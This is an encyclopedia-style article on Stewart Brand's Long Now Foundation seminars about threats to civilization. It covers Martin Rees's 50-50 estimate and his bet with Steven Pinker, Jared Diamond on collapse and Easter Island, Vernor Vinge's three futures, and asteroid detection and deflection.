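# Stewart Brand and the Long Now seminars on threats to civilization

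## The Long Now seminars and Brand's part in them

The Long Now seminars are a series of public talks in San Francisco, held roughly once a month, that the American writer Stewart Brand started in 2003. They belong to the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years. The series was first called Seminars About Long-term Thinking, or SALT, and is now called Long Now Talks. Most speakers have discussed subjects such as cities, endangered languages, old film footage or quantum computing. A few have asked whether civilization will survive asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered disease and environmental damage. Brand hosted most of the talks on these threats. Two decades after the first seminar, he argued that civilization will carry on and that talk of "existential threats" does harm.

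### Brand and the foundation

Brand, born in 1938, became known for the *Whole Earth Catalog* of 1968, a thick illustrated guide to tools and books that became a fixture of the American counterculture. He later co-founded The WELL, an early online community, and Global Business Network, a consultancy that helped companies imagine alternative futures. His website also lists a 2026 book on maintenance and Revive & Restore, a group that uses biotechnology to help endangered species and hopes to bring back extinct ones.

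Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and the musician Brian Eno founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996, originally as the Clock/Library Project. In a text on its first quarter century, the foundation quotes Brand's original aim, "to help get civilization out of its pathologically short attention span". He wanted something that would do for time what photographs of the whole Earth had done for space. The foundation uses "the long now" to mean the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000.

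The Long Now Foundation's best-known project is a mechanical clock for a remote site on Jeff Bezos's land in West Texas. Its builders mean it to run for 10,000 years. It is partly a work of art, intended mainly to make visitors think about how long that is. Heaney, in *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation*, adds that the clock should outlast present civilization and serve as a bridge to the societies that come after it. The Rosetta disc has a similar purpose. It is made of metal, measures a few inches across, and carries pages of text in about 1,500 languages. The text is tiny but not digital, because digital formats go out of use within decades, and anyone with an eighteenth-century microscope could read it. One copy travelled to a comet aboard the European spacecraft Rosetta.

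Both objects allow for the possibility that the present civilization will end and others will follow it. The foundation was therefore thinking about collapse, and what might survive it, before the first seminar.

### How a seminar worked

The fullest description of the evenings is *SALT* (Brand, 2014), which came out of a conversation with John Brockman, the literary agent who ran the website Edge. Brand called himself the curator. He found and invited the speakers, who spoke without a fee. Many had just written a book, which suited him because he wanted people who had worked on a subject at book length and could hold a stage for most of an hour. He mixed famous speakers with people the audience did not know yet, because he thought regulars would trust him as long as he did not disappoint them twice in a row.

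During each talk, members of the audience, which usually numbered more than 500, wrote questions on cards and signed them. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and a member of the foundation's board, went through the cards and passed them to Brand as the talk ended. Brand then joined the speaker on stage and asked the audience's questions and his own for about half an hour. Afterwards he wrote a summary of a few hundred words, which went out by email and onto the foundation's website. He found writing the summary the hardest part of the job and in some ways the most interesting.

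The question cards were in use by the second seminar, which the futurist Schwartz gave in December 2003. In the transcript (Schwartz, 2003), Brand explains the cards to the audience and says he will process the questions himself, so Kelly's sorting seems to have come later. Schwartz also says that Brand had pressed him to take the "really long view" seriously, and that he had then rethought his usual methods for a span of centuries or millennia. A decade later, Brand was still encouraging speakers to go beyond their usual approach. He told Brockman that authors on tour tend to give their standard talk automatically, and that the foundation's framing makes them depart from it. As an example, he cited Anne Neuberger of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, whom he had invited in 2014 to discuss daily threats alongside long-term norms of privacy.

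Brand picked the speakers, often influenced their subjects, asked the questions and wrote the summaries. Few lecture series are shaped so heavily by one person, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the speakers themselves thought.

### Debates without a winner

Some evenings had two speakers who disagreed. Brand described to Brockman a format that makes it difficult for them to talk past each other:

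1. The audience decides, by a show of hands and some yelling, who goes first.
2. The first debater has 15 minutes to make a case.
3. The opponent spends ten minutes asking questions, in the manner of an interviewer who wants to hear more.
4. The opponent then summarizes the case until the first debater agrees that the summary is right.
5. The two swap roles and repeat the process, after which Brand brings in questions from the audience.

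Nobody declares a winner in the debates. Brand thought the debaters did not need to persuade each other, and that the audience gained from watching them discover how small some of their differences were.

His example was the debate of 28 April 2008 between the historian Niall Ferguson and Peter Schwartz, on pessimism and optimism about progress. The foundation's page for the debate, *Historian vs. Futurist on Human Progress* (Ferguson and Schwartz, 2008), suggests that they differed considerably. Schwartz saw history as basically improving, with a constant chance of getting things wrong, and described Ferguson's view as the reverse. Ferguson compared him to the people who thought before 1914 that trade and technology had made war impossible, and Schwartz agreed that the parallel was worrying. When an audience member asked at the end which attitude was more useful, Schwartz said that optimism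 lets people imagine how to overcome a problem, and Ferguson said that one must always focus on the worst case. The format usefully made their disagreement clear, but it could not show who was right about the next century.

### The series since 2019

Brand curated the seminars for sixteen years and stepped back in 2019. Alexander Rose, then the Long Now Foundation's executive director, took over as curator. The foundation later relaunched the series with wider themes, including art made with neural networks and relations between species. The foundation says in *Talks* that the series has had more than 400 speakers.

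The seminar series no longer has one regular host. Kelly interviewed the researcher Kate Crawford in 2025, the writer Michael Pollan hosted Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson the same year, and the publisher Eden Pearlstein hosted the philosopher Báyò Akómoláfé at the Fort Mason Center in the 2026 season. Juliann Witt, the programs manager, leads the live events. Rebecca Lendl began running the Long Now Foundation in early 2023, and in 2026 the foundation announced that she would leave in September and that the board was looking for a successor. Brand still sits on the board, which Mick Costigan chairs.

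### Which talks dealt with threats

The speakers who worried about the future had different concerns, and they often used imprecise words.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that struck 66 million years ago, might kill everyone.

A *global catastrophe* kills or harms people on a world scale, but the world can recover from it. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but the world's population kept growing in the following decades.

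*Collapse* is the rapid loss of a society's population, institutions and skills, whether or not it later recovers. Around 1200 BC the palace states of Greece fell within a few decades, and the Greeks then had no writing for about four centuries.

One kind of threat can lead to another. A bad enough pandemic could bring down governments, and a worldwide collapse with no recovery would count as an existential catastrophe. But evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others. The fall of the Greek palaces shows that complex societies can break down, but it is weak evidence about whether humanity could die out, since people elsewhere hardly noticed. Brand himself blurred the distinction in 2014, when he said that finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids would prove that we are smarter than the dinosaurs. Most of the asteroids that astronomers have yet to find could wreck a city or a region,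 but very few could wipe out humanity.

The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View*, which runs to October 2024, has 285 entries. Nineteen of these are parts of a single event, a relay of short conversations in 2010. On a fairly strict reading, fourteen of the other 266 have a threat to civilization, the fall of a society or the disappearance of humanity as a main subject.

| Year | Speaker | Title | Subject |
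|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Rusty Schweickart | The Asteroid Threat Over the Next 100,000 Years | Asteroid impact |
| 2005 | Jared Diamond | How Societies Fail-And Sometimes Succeed | Collapse of past societies |
| 2007 | Vernor Vinge | What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen? | A future without superhuman machines |
| 2007 | Brian Fagan | We Are Not the First to Suffer Through Climate Change | Climate in history |
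| 2009 | Dmitry Orlov | Social Collapse Best Practices | Living through a collapse |
| 2010 | Alan Weisman | World Without Us, World With Us | The Earth after humans |
| 2010 | David Eagleman | Six Easy Steps to Avert the Collapse of Civilization | Preventing collapse |
| 2010 | Martin Rees | Life's Future in the Cosmos | Humanity's long-term prospects |
| 2010 | Richard Rhodes | Twilight of the Bombs | Nuclear weapons |
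| 2012 | Mark Lynas | The Nine Planetary Boundaries | Environmental limits |
| 2013 | Ed Lu | Anthropocene Astronomy | Asteroid impact |
| 2013 | Craig Childs | Apocalyptic Planet | Natural upheavals |
| 2016 | Eric Cline | 1177 B.C.: When Civilization Collapsed | Bronze Age collapse |
| 2019 | Martin Rees | Prospects for Humanity | Dangers of this century |

That is about 5 percent of the programme. A looser count that includes talks on climate policy, epidemics, quarantine and synthetic biology comes to perhaps thirty, or one in nine. Some entries are debatable, but danger is not the main subject of the series by any reasonable count. Over the same years, audiences heard Matt Ridley on "Deep Optimism", Steven Pinker on the decline of violence and Jesse Ausubel on the rebound of nature. Brand told Brockman that Pinker's news was "fantastic".

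All fourteen talks date from 2019 or earlier, but later seminars have also covered threats to civilization. In early 2026, according to the Long Now Foundation, Indy Johar argued that climate shocks will cascade across borders and that civilization needs to keep its options open. Speakers in the newer talks tend to treat danger as the general condition of the age, while earlier speakers more often assessed the severity of a single hazard.

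### The long frame as a source of comfort

The Long Now Foundation is devoted to the next 10,000 years, but it gives little time to threats that might end civilization before then. This may be partly because of how Brand believes a long time frame affects people. When they step back from the cycles of news, business and elections, he told Brockman, "a certain comfort comes with that". He thought it also brings optimism and a sense of responsibility.

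His example was climate change. Nobody can solve it in five years, and people who try to think of it that way lose heart. As a problem of 100 or 200 years, within a frame of 10,000, it looked "pretty workable" to him, because people can keep at it for decades, trying many small measures and adding up the ones that work, without knowing today what the whole solution will be. He said the same of hunger and injustice.

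Brand offered this as an impression from years of running the foundation and had no measurements to back it. It is plausible as psychology, but as a guide to action it suits some problems much better than others. Hunger and injustice leave room for trial and error, because people can replace a failed policy with a better one. The idea suits climate change less well, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and each decade of delay adds to the warming in later decades. Brand wanted people to "bear down year after year," but someone less diligent could take the same comfort as permission to wait.

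A long view makes slow problems look easier, but it can make rare, sudden disasters look larger. If a hazard has one chance in a thousand of striking in any century, most people would ignore it over one lifetime. Over 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, the chance that it strikes at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. Brand's account in 2014 dealt only with slow problems.

### Summaries and speakers

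Most of the easily available material about the seminars is not in the speakers' own words. The foundation's page for a talk normally has an announcement written before the event or a summary written after it. The page for *On Interdependence* (Thurston and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), for instance, describes what the two planned to discuss that October. What speakers say may differ from what was announced.

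The summaries are better evidence, but each condenses an hour of talk and half an hour of questions into a page. Brand usually wrote them and chose what to include, though Brand (2013), in *Stewart Brand*, his home page at the time, notes that Kelly or the forecaster Paul Saffo wrote some of them when he was out of town. The summaries also include opinions about the evening. The one for the 2008 debate calls it "riveting" and preserves the best lines on both sides, but omits the step Brand considered central to the format, in which each man had to restate the other's case until his opponent was satisfied.

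Most of the talks have recordings, and a few early seminars have transcripts. The transcript of Schwartz's talk is rough and gives Brand's name as "Stewart Brian", but it preserves hesitations, jokes and qualifications that a summary would cut. Where only a summary is available, a phrase in quotation marks is probably close to what the speaker said, but Brand may well have chosen the order of the points, the emphasis on each and how the summary ends.

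## The case that civilization could fail: Martin Rees, Jared Diamond and Vernor Vinge

Martin Rees, Jared Diamond and Vernor Vinge gave Long Now audiences different reasons to think civilization could fail. Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, worried about powerful technology in the hands of small groups. Diamond, a geographer, described societies that ruined their own land while their rulers ignored the damage. Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, pointed out that humanity has only one civilization to learn from.

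### Rees's two seminars

Rees first spoke on 2 August 2010, at a planetarium in the hills above Oakland. Most of Brand's summary of *Life's Future in the Cosmos* (Rees, 2010) is about astronomy: dark energy, planets around other stars, and the places in the solar system where life might exist. Rees argued that living things are the most complex objects known, so a flea is more complicated than a star. The Sun is less than halfway through its life, and in the six billion years it has left, creatures may appear that are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond microbes. Nobody knows whether life exists anywhere else. The summary ends with a single sentence on people's duty, now that they are stewards of the planet, to keep life's possibilities open in this part of the universe.

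The advance publicity was gloomier than Brand's summary. Bay Area Science's event listing, *Life's Future in the Cosmos* (2010), gave Rees's view that civilization has about a 50-50 chance of getting through this century intact. Brand's summary leaves out this estimate and makes the evening sound like a fairly hopeful talk about the universe.

Rees returned on 14 January 2019, after publishing *On the Future*. In its text for *Prospects for Humanity* (Rees, 2019), the foundation states that civilization's greatest danger comes from civilization itself, which now operates at planetary scale. It quotes Rees on the need to think globally, rationally and long-term, then adds, "And we can." The text only introduces the talk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees co-founded at Cambridge, reprinted it under the word "Introduction" in *Lord Martin Rees Long Now Foundation*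 (2019). Rees's books and interviews are a better guide to his reasoning.

### Why Rees thinks this century matters so much

Rees starts from the length of the future. In *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003), he recalls the first animals to crawl onto land, more than 300 million years ago. Killing them could have endangered the evolution of all land animals. He thinks whatever comes after humans may depend on them in a similar way. In *Curtains For Us All?* (Rees, 2017), he suggests that our successors will probably be electronic, and that it hardly matters whether they take one century or several to appear, because either is an instant compared with the billions of years ahead.

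He then argues that the present is unusual. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, he writes that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, and that this is the first in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere. Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the 2003 book, includes his image of aliens watching the Earth from far away. They would have seen slow change for billions of years, then a burst of activity in the last hundred-millionth of the planet's age, about 45 years. They would wonder whether its inhabitants would survive.

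The danger in these seminars comes from people. Rees worries little about asteroids because astronomers know the odds of an impact, and they are low. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about his book *On the Future*, he describes two kinds of human threat. A larger and more demanding population may push the climate and ecosystems past tipping points, and new technology may allow a small group, or even one person, to cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose.

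Rees has said most about the second kind, and biology is his main example. A nuclear weapon requires large, conspicuous facilities, but someone with access to an ordinary laboratory could modify a pathogen. In Quanta Magazine's *On the Best Use of Science to Safeguard Humanity*, he describes his worst nightmare as a fanatic who thinks the world has too many people and releases a pathogen. He says the global village will have its village idiots, and that they could have "global range". He doubts that regulation can prevent such a release, because governments have failed to enforce drug and tax laws worldwide.

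The danger depends heavily on how many people have the skill. Suppose that each of them has one chance in 100 million of starting a disastrous pandemic in any year, by malice or by mistake. The chance of at least one disaster in a century is then about 0.1 percent with a thousand such people and about 63 percent with a million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Rees can believe that nearly everyone is harmless and still be alarmed by the spread of biotechnology.

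Rees argues that billions of years are at stake, but they would be lost only if humanity died out or permanently lost the ability to produce successors. He thinks extinction is very unlikely, and the disasters he expects would leave survivors. If civilization fell and recovered within a thousand years, the loss would be terrible for the people who lived through it but tiny on a scale of six billion years. His argument therefore holds only if a fallen civilization might never recover, or might be much easier to wipe out.

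### What the 50-50 odds measure

In *Our Final Hour*, Rees gives his famous estimate that the chance of "our present civilisation" lasting until the end of the century is "no better than fifty-fifty" (quoted in Yetman, 2026, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*).

The Vision interviewers asked Rees whether he was predicting the end of the world. He said no. He meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought human extinction was unlikely. The 2010 announcement is close to this, although "intact" is a stricter standard, since a civilization could survive a disaster without being intact.

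Other people turned the figure into odds of extinction. *The Economist*, introducing an interview with Rees ten days before his second seminar, wrote that he had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50 percent. Even CSER reprinted that line on its website (*The Economist*, 2019). Yetman quotes the book correctly, but under a headline about humanity's odds of surviving. Rees's publishers share the blame. The details printed with *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the diplomat Crispin Tickell's review of the British edition, give the book's subtitle as "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival".

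Reading Rees's 50 percent estimate as the chance of human extinction nearly reverses his view. He told Undark that it is "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", though he expected a bumpy ride and thought we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks.

Rees did not calculate his 50-50 odds. He told Vision that he was no expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were. He also said the odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the next hundred years would go well or badly, so the figure sounds partly like a way of saying he did not know. Tickell, who had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, had no calculation either.

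The years since 2003 do little to settle whether Rees was right, because he too should have expected civilization to survive this long. If the risk were the same every year, even odds of disaster over the 97 years to 2100 would mean a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, and civilization would have had roughly an 85 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. If the danger grows as technology spreads, as he believes, surviving the early years is even weaker evidence against his estimate.

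### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees also posted a much narrower prediction on Long Bets, a site the Long Now Foundation started in 2002 to make forecasters more accountable. He predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. People who post on the site give their names, an argument and a sum of money, and the winnings go to charity. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) lists the prediction as Bet 9, with stakes of $400. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side in 2017.

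Rees used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. Under further terms that Ostertag reproduces in *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so a million deaths were not required. Deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly would not count.

The two men set out their disagreement in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would imply. But he thought that any specific kind of extreme event was unlikely if it had never happened before. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, defections or surveillance.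 He added that pessimists get an unearned reputation for seriousness.

Rees replied that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, as in financial markets, and that even one successful bioterrorist attack would be too many. He could point to the escape of foot-and-mouth disease from a British laboratory in 2007 and to experiments with viruses. In 2011 two research groups had made the H5N1 bird flu virus both more virulent and easier to transmit. In 2018 a Canadian team reported synthesizing the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could build smallpox.

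Pinker's argument from past experience is strong when conditions stay the same, but weaker for biotechnology, because far more people can alter a virus now than a generation ago. His point about competence is harder to answer. It suggests that Rees, who had written of "thousands - even millions" of people with the capability by 2020, counted many who could follow a laboratory procedure but could not carry out a catastrophe. That objection applies better to deliberate attacks than to accidents, which also happen to competent people.

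Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But both men thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology remained possible, and they agreed to wait.

Ridley, the science writer who had given the seminar on "Deep Optimism", described the eventual compromise in the *Spectator* in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of that year, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to the magazine, Pinker confirmed that he and Rees had agreed to rely on a question at the forecasting site Metaculus about whether at least two agencies would make such a claim before 1 January 2025.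 Metaculus resolved the question as "No", so Pinker won by the test they had chosen.

Neither man thought this answered the scientific question. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who won the bet, put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6, which would mean Rees had been right. Ridley argues for a laboratory origin and thinks the agencies kept silent out of inertia. Parenti (2026), in *The great Covid reckoning*, also argues for a leak and cites the CIA's conclusion that one was likely. According to a March 2026 article on Science-Based Medicine's *lab leak* page, the science still makes a natural origin much more likely.

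The bet has little bearing on the 50-50 estimate, whoever deserved to win. Covid killed millions of people, far more than the bet's threshold, and disrupted nearly every country, but civilization carried on. A catastrophic nuclear war would be far worse. The pandemic did show how quickly an infection can now reach the whole world, which is a large part of what worries Rees.

### Diamond on why societies fail

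While Rees described mostly new dangers, Diamond looked for causes of collapse that recur in history. He spoke on 15 July 2005 to an overflowing theatre at Fort Mason. According to Brand's summary of *How Societies Fail* (Diamond, 2005), Diamond first planned his book *Collapse* as 18 chapters on 18 collapses, including those of the Maya and the Norse in Greenland. He then decided to include successes, such as Tokugawa Japan, which reversed a dangerous loss of forest, and Iceland, which learned to manage a fragile landscape. Including them made the study better, because a list of failures cannot show that short-sighted rulers cause collapse. The societies that survived may have had equally short-sighted rulers.

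Diamond said everyone asks how people could be so dumb, and he gave several answers. People may fail to perceive a problem, especially one that develops slowly, such as climate change. Or they may see it, but clans or industries have conflicting interests and no higher authority can settle them. They may also fail to study the past. He saw a general failure to think long-term behind these problems, which often happens when elites do not suffer the consequences of their decisions. Maya kings could ignore the soil erosion that was destroying their crops. Wealthy Americans could buy private security, schooling and pensions, and the United States could behave like a gated community toward the rest of the world.

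The point about elites is the most useful of these because it explains how a society can know about a problem and still do nothing. It also suggests checking whether the people who make a decision will have to live with the results. Rees makes the related point that, on climate change, politicians must ask voters for sacrifices that benefit people in distant countries 50 years later.

Brand, who hosted the talk, added two items of his own to the summary. One was a question from the audience about whether Diamond agreed with "Stewart Brand's view" that climate change justifies more nuclear power. To Brand's surprise, Diamond was persuaded that nuclear power was one important way to cut emissions.

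### The dispute over Easter Island

Diamond's most vivid example was Easter Island. In his account, its people carved and moved statues weighing up to 80 tons and cut down their forest until they had no wood for fishing canoes. They then turned to cannibalism, and the population fell by 90 percent in a few years. His students at UCLA had tried to imagine what the man who cut down the last tree, in 1680, could have said. One suggestion was "Our advancing technology will solve this problem."

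Other researchers reject much of this story. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who gave a Long Now seminar on the island in 2013, argue that its population was never very large and did not crash before Europeans arrived in 1722. They blame much of the deforestation on rats that came with the first settlers and ate the palm nuts, and the later disaster on foreign diseases and slave raids. Research published in 2024 supports them. Geneticists who sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders found no sign of a severe population crash in the 1600s, and archaeologists who mapped the island's stone-covered gardens concluded that the gardens could have fed only a few thousand people.

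Both sides accept that Easter Island's forest disappeared, but they disagree about whether the society collapsed as a result. Diamond's claim that it did now looks doubtful. His other cases do not depend on Easter Island, but it was his clearest example of a people destroying themselves without outside help, and it is a poor basis for warnings about the whole planet.

### Vinge's three futures

Vinge spoke on 15 February 2007. He expected a technological singularity, the point at which people create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual way. Nobody can usefully plan beyond such an event, so for a seminar on long-term thinking he asked what would happen if it never came. In his slides, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he assumed that software never catches up with hardware. In this scenario, huge projects fail, demand for better chips dries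 up, and research stagnates in an "Age of Failed Dreams". Software has since advanced far beyond what the scenario allows, but his questions about survival do not depend on that scenario.

He described three paths from there:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. The missiles fly on one "bad afternoon".
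- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and living standards rise everywhere. Much longer lives give people a personal interest in the distant future.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters keep knocking civilization down and it keeps recovering. Archaeologists become heroes because they can recover lost tools and techniques.

Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he feared nuclear war more than most dangers because very clever people work on making it more destructive. He could think of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". He said we know almost nothing about how deep the cycles of collapse and recovery would be or how long they would last, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

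Brand's summary of Vinge's talk differs from the slides in two places. Brand writes that Vinge thought the Wheel of Time "the most probable" of the three, but in the slides Vinge calls it only more plausible than the Golden Age and does not rank it against nuclear war. Brand also reports that Vinge considered a singularity the most likely outcome. In the slides, Vinge calls it the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome and refers to *Our Final Hour* for the catastrophes. Vinge may have spoken more loosely on stage than he wrote, but both differences make his view less bleak in Brand's summary.

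### A single experiment on one planet

Vinge mainly worried that nobody can measure the risks he described. He noted that one person cannot tell which diet is dangerous by trying it, but researchers can find out by following thousands of people for decades, as the Framingham study did for heart disease. Humanity cannot do the same for civilizations, because it has "essentially one experiment to observe".

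Confident estimates of civilization's chances, high or low, deserve distrust because we have only one record to judge from. People say nuclear deterrence works because the world survived the twentieth century, but that survival is weak evidence that the policy was safe rather than lucky. If the chance of surviving the Cold War was 95 percent, most such worlds would have come through it, and if it was 50 percent, about half would have. The survivors would have the same record in either case. The same objection applies to Rees's even odds. Diamond could compare the Maya with the Icelanders because their societies were largely separate, and when one failed, others carried on. We have no such comparison for a global civilization, and no neighbours could take over if it failed.

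Vinge proposed creating more experiments, in self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth. Over many centuries, thousands of settlements could each have a separate history and share by radio what they had learned. He thought the first obstacle was the launch cost, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. He wanted governments to reject any major programme of human spaceflight that did not aim to cut that cost at least tenfold. He admitted that cheap access to space would be dangerous in the short run, because anyone who had it would be very close to being able to cause mass destruction.

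Vinge's slides name Rees among those who had revived the idea of space settlements. Rees later saw a much narrower role for them. He told Undark that mass emigration to Mars was "a dangerous delusion", because nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as the top of Everest, and ordinary people have no "Planet B". He was happy for a few adventurers to go at their own risk, and expected their descendants to redesign themselves into a new species. A self-sufficient colony would protect against a disaster confined to Earth, but it would probably take generations to build, and Rees and Vinge both feared disasters that could come sooner.

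## The case that the dangers can be managed: asteroids, nuclear weapons and Eagleman's six steps

Space settlements would at best let some people outlive a disaster on Earth, but other Long Now speakers wanted to prevent such disasters. The former astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu explained how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. The historian Richard Rhodes thought nations might give up nuclear weapons, and the neuroscientist David Eagleman thought the internet could protect civilization from what had ruined earlier ones. Since they spoke, asteroid defence has advanced greatly, but nuclear arms control has largely collapsed.

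### Schweickart's odds

Schweickart spoke to about 240 people on 12 March 2004 and left the next day to lobby Congress. In his summary of *The Asteroid Threat Over the Next 100,000 Years* (Schweickart, 2004), Brand called the talk "the most long-now Seminar yet".

The talk centred on a chart of how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth. Small ones are far more common than large ones, and the relation is so regular that Schweickart could read the odds for the next 100,000 years off the chart.

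Those 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries. If an impact has a chance *p* of happening in any one century, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without one is (1 − *p*)^1000. Schweickart gave a 10 percent chance of an impact that damages the whole planet, so (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.9, and *p* is about 0.01 percent. An even chance gives (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.5, and *p* is about 0.07 percent. Ten of the common impacts in 1,000 centuries is an average of one per hundred centuries.

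| Asteroid | Energy in megatons | Over 100,000 years | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough for planet-scale damage | 100,000 | 10% chance | about 0.01% |
| 500 metres | 6,000 | Even chance | about 0.07% |
| 200 metres | 400 | About 10 impacts | about 1% |
| 70 metres | 15 | About 100 impacts | about 10% |

For comparison, the largest bomb ever tested released 58 megatons. The asteroid that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 released 11 and flattened 2,100 square kilometres of forest. Only the smallest asteroids in the table are at all likely to strike within a lifetime, and most of those would hit the sea or thinly settled land. Over 100,000 years, there is about an even chance of an explosion that could destroy an area the size of Texas.

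These odds assume that nobody intervenes. Schweickart thought people now had the knowledge and ability to prevent such impacts, "if not yet the will". Leighton Read, a sponsor of the series, said this was a rare case in which people can predict the distant future, at least statistically, and Brand added that they can also do something about it.

### How to move an asteroid

A collision requires the asteroid and the Earth to reach the same place at the same time, so a small change in timing can prevent it. According to Schweickart's figures, lengthening or shortening a two-year orbit by 40 seconds is enough. That requires changing the asteroid's speed of some 66,000 miles an hour by only 1/200 of a mile per hour, or about two millimetres a second.

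The Earth takes about three and a half minutes to move by its own radius, so a single delay of 40 seconds would not turn a direct hit into a miss. But the delay recurs on every orbit, and after five or six orbits, or roughly 11 years, the total is long enough for a miss. With only two years' warning, the push would have to be much harder.

Schweickart thought the push could come from either a sudden blow, such as a nuclear explosion, or slow, guided pressure. He preferred the slow method and had been lead author on a magazine article about an "asteroid tugboat" with a nuclear-powered engine. He also noted that some advocates of nuclear explosions wanted a way around the treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of space.

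A tugboat has trouble with a spinning asteroid because the direction of its push keeps changing. The evening before the talk, Danny Hillis suggested a "tractor beam" that would use gravity instead of contact. One of Schweickart's colleagues had come up with the same idea a few weeks earlier. The spacecraft, now known as a gravity tractor, hovers beside the asteroid with its engines angled so that the exhaust misses the surface. Gravity pulls the two toward each other, and because the engines keep the spacecraft from falling onto the asteroid, the asteroid slowly follows it.

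The spacecraft gives the asteroid an acceleration of *Gm*/*d*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *m* the mass of the spacecraft and *d* its distance from the asteroid's centre. A 20-tonne spacecraft at 150 metres would change the asteroid's speed by about two millimetres a second in a year, as Schweickart's example requires. The method is weaker for big asteroids because the spacecraft has to stay farther from the centre. No mission has tried it yet.

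### Lu's telescope

Nine years later, on 18 June 2013, Lu told a Long Now audience that deflecting asteroids was easier than finding them. According to Brand's summary of *Anthropocene Astronomy* (Lu, 2013), Lu thought a rocket could ram an asteroid from behind and speed it up just enough to deflect it, and that money would follow once people knew when and where it would strike. Astronomers had located about 10,000 of the roughly one million near-Earth objects more than 50 metres across, or 1 percent.

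Schweickart and Lu's B612 Foundation, named after the Little Prince's asteroid, proposed to find most of the rest with a space telescope called Sentinel. It would follow Venus's path around the Sun and look away from the Sun for the infrared glow of warm asteroids. Lu wanted to build it with $200 million in private donations and launch it in 2018.

Lu gave a 1 percent chance, within "our children's lifetime", of an impact that could kill 100 million people. Because 100 million is close to a worst case, multiplying the two figures to get a million expected deaths gives far too high a toll. If the average impact of that size killed only a hundredth as many, the expected toll would still be 10,000, and the Sentinel telescope would cost $20,000 per life saved if it allowed people to prevent those deaths. On these assumptions Sentinel was a good buy, although a deflection mission would cost extra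 if the telescope found something to deflect.

Kevin Kelly opened the summary by calling the talk one of the most important in the series. He wrote that if B612 were not already doing the work, "it would make a perfect Long Now project". Brand agreed and asked readers to consider the summary "a pitch to donate to the cause". He said Sentinel would cost less than half as much as the refit of San Francisco's Museum of Modern Art, and promised that its funders could "save the whole world, permanently". Brand was raising money as well as reporting, so his stronger claims need checking.

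### Asteroid defence in 2026

Lu did not attract enough donors, and Sentinel never flew. Scientific American reported that B612 raised $1.6 million in 2013, the year of the seminar, when Sentinel required $30 million to $40 million a year. NASA had agreed in 2012 to provide help worth about $30 million, but ended the agreement in 2015 after B612 missed its technical deadlines. Lu replied in a statement, quoted by SpaceNews, that money for large private space projects "has historically been difficult" to secure.

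Brand had praised the project's "non-government efficiency", but governments have paid for most of the progress since. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The collision changed its speed by between two and three millimetres a second, slightly more than in Schweickart's example. This supports Lu's view that deflection is feasible, at least for asteroids of that size. An asteroid a kilometre wide would be about 250 times heavier, so the same collision would change its speed by only about 1/250 as much.

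NASA is also building its own infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will watch from a point between the Earth and the Sun. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. In September 2026, Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World* gave a launch date of September 2027. On the ground, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a ten-year survey of the southern sky, as the US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced on 30 June. By September the observatory had discovered at least 35,000 asteroids, 47 of them near the Earth.

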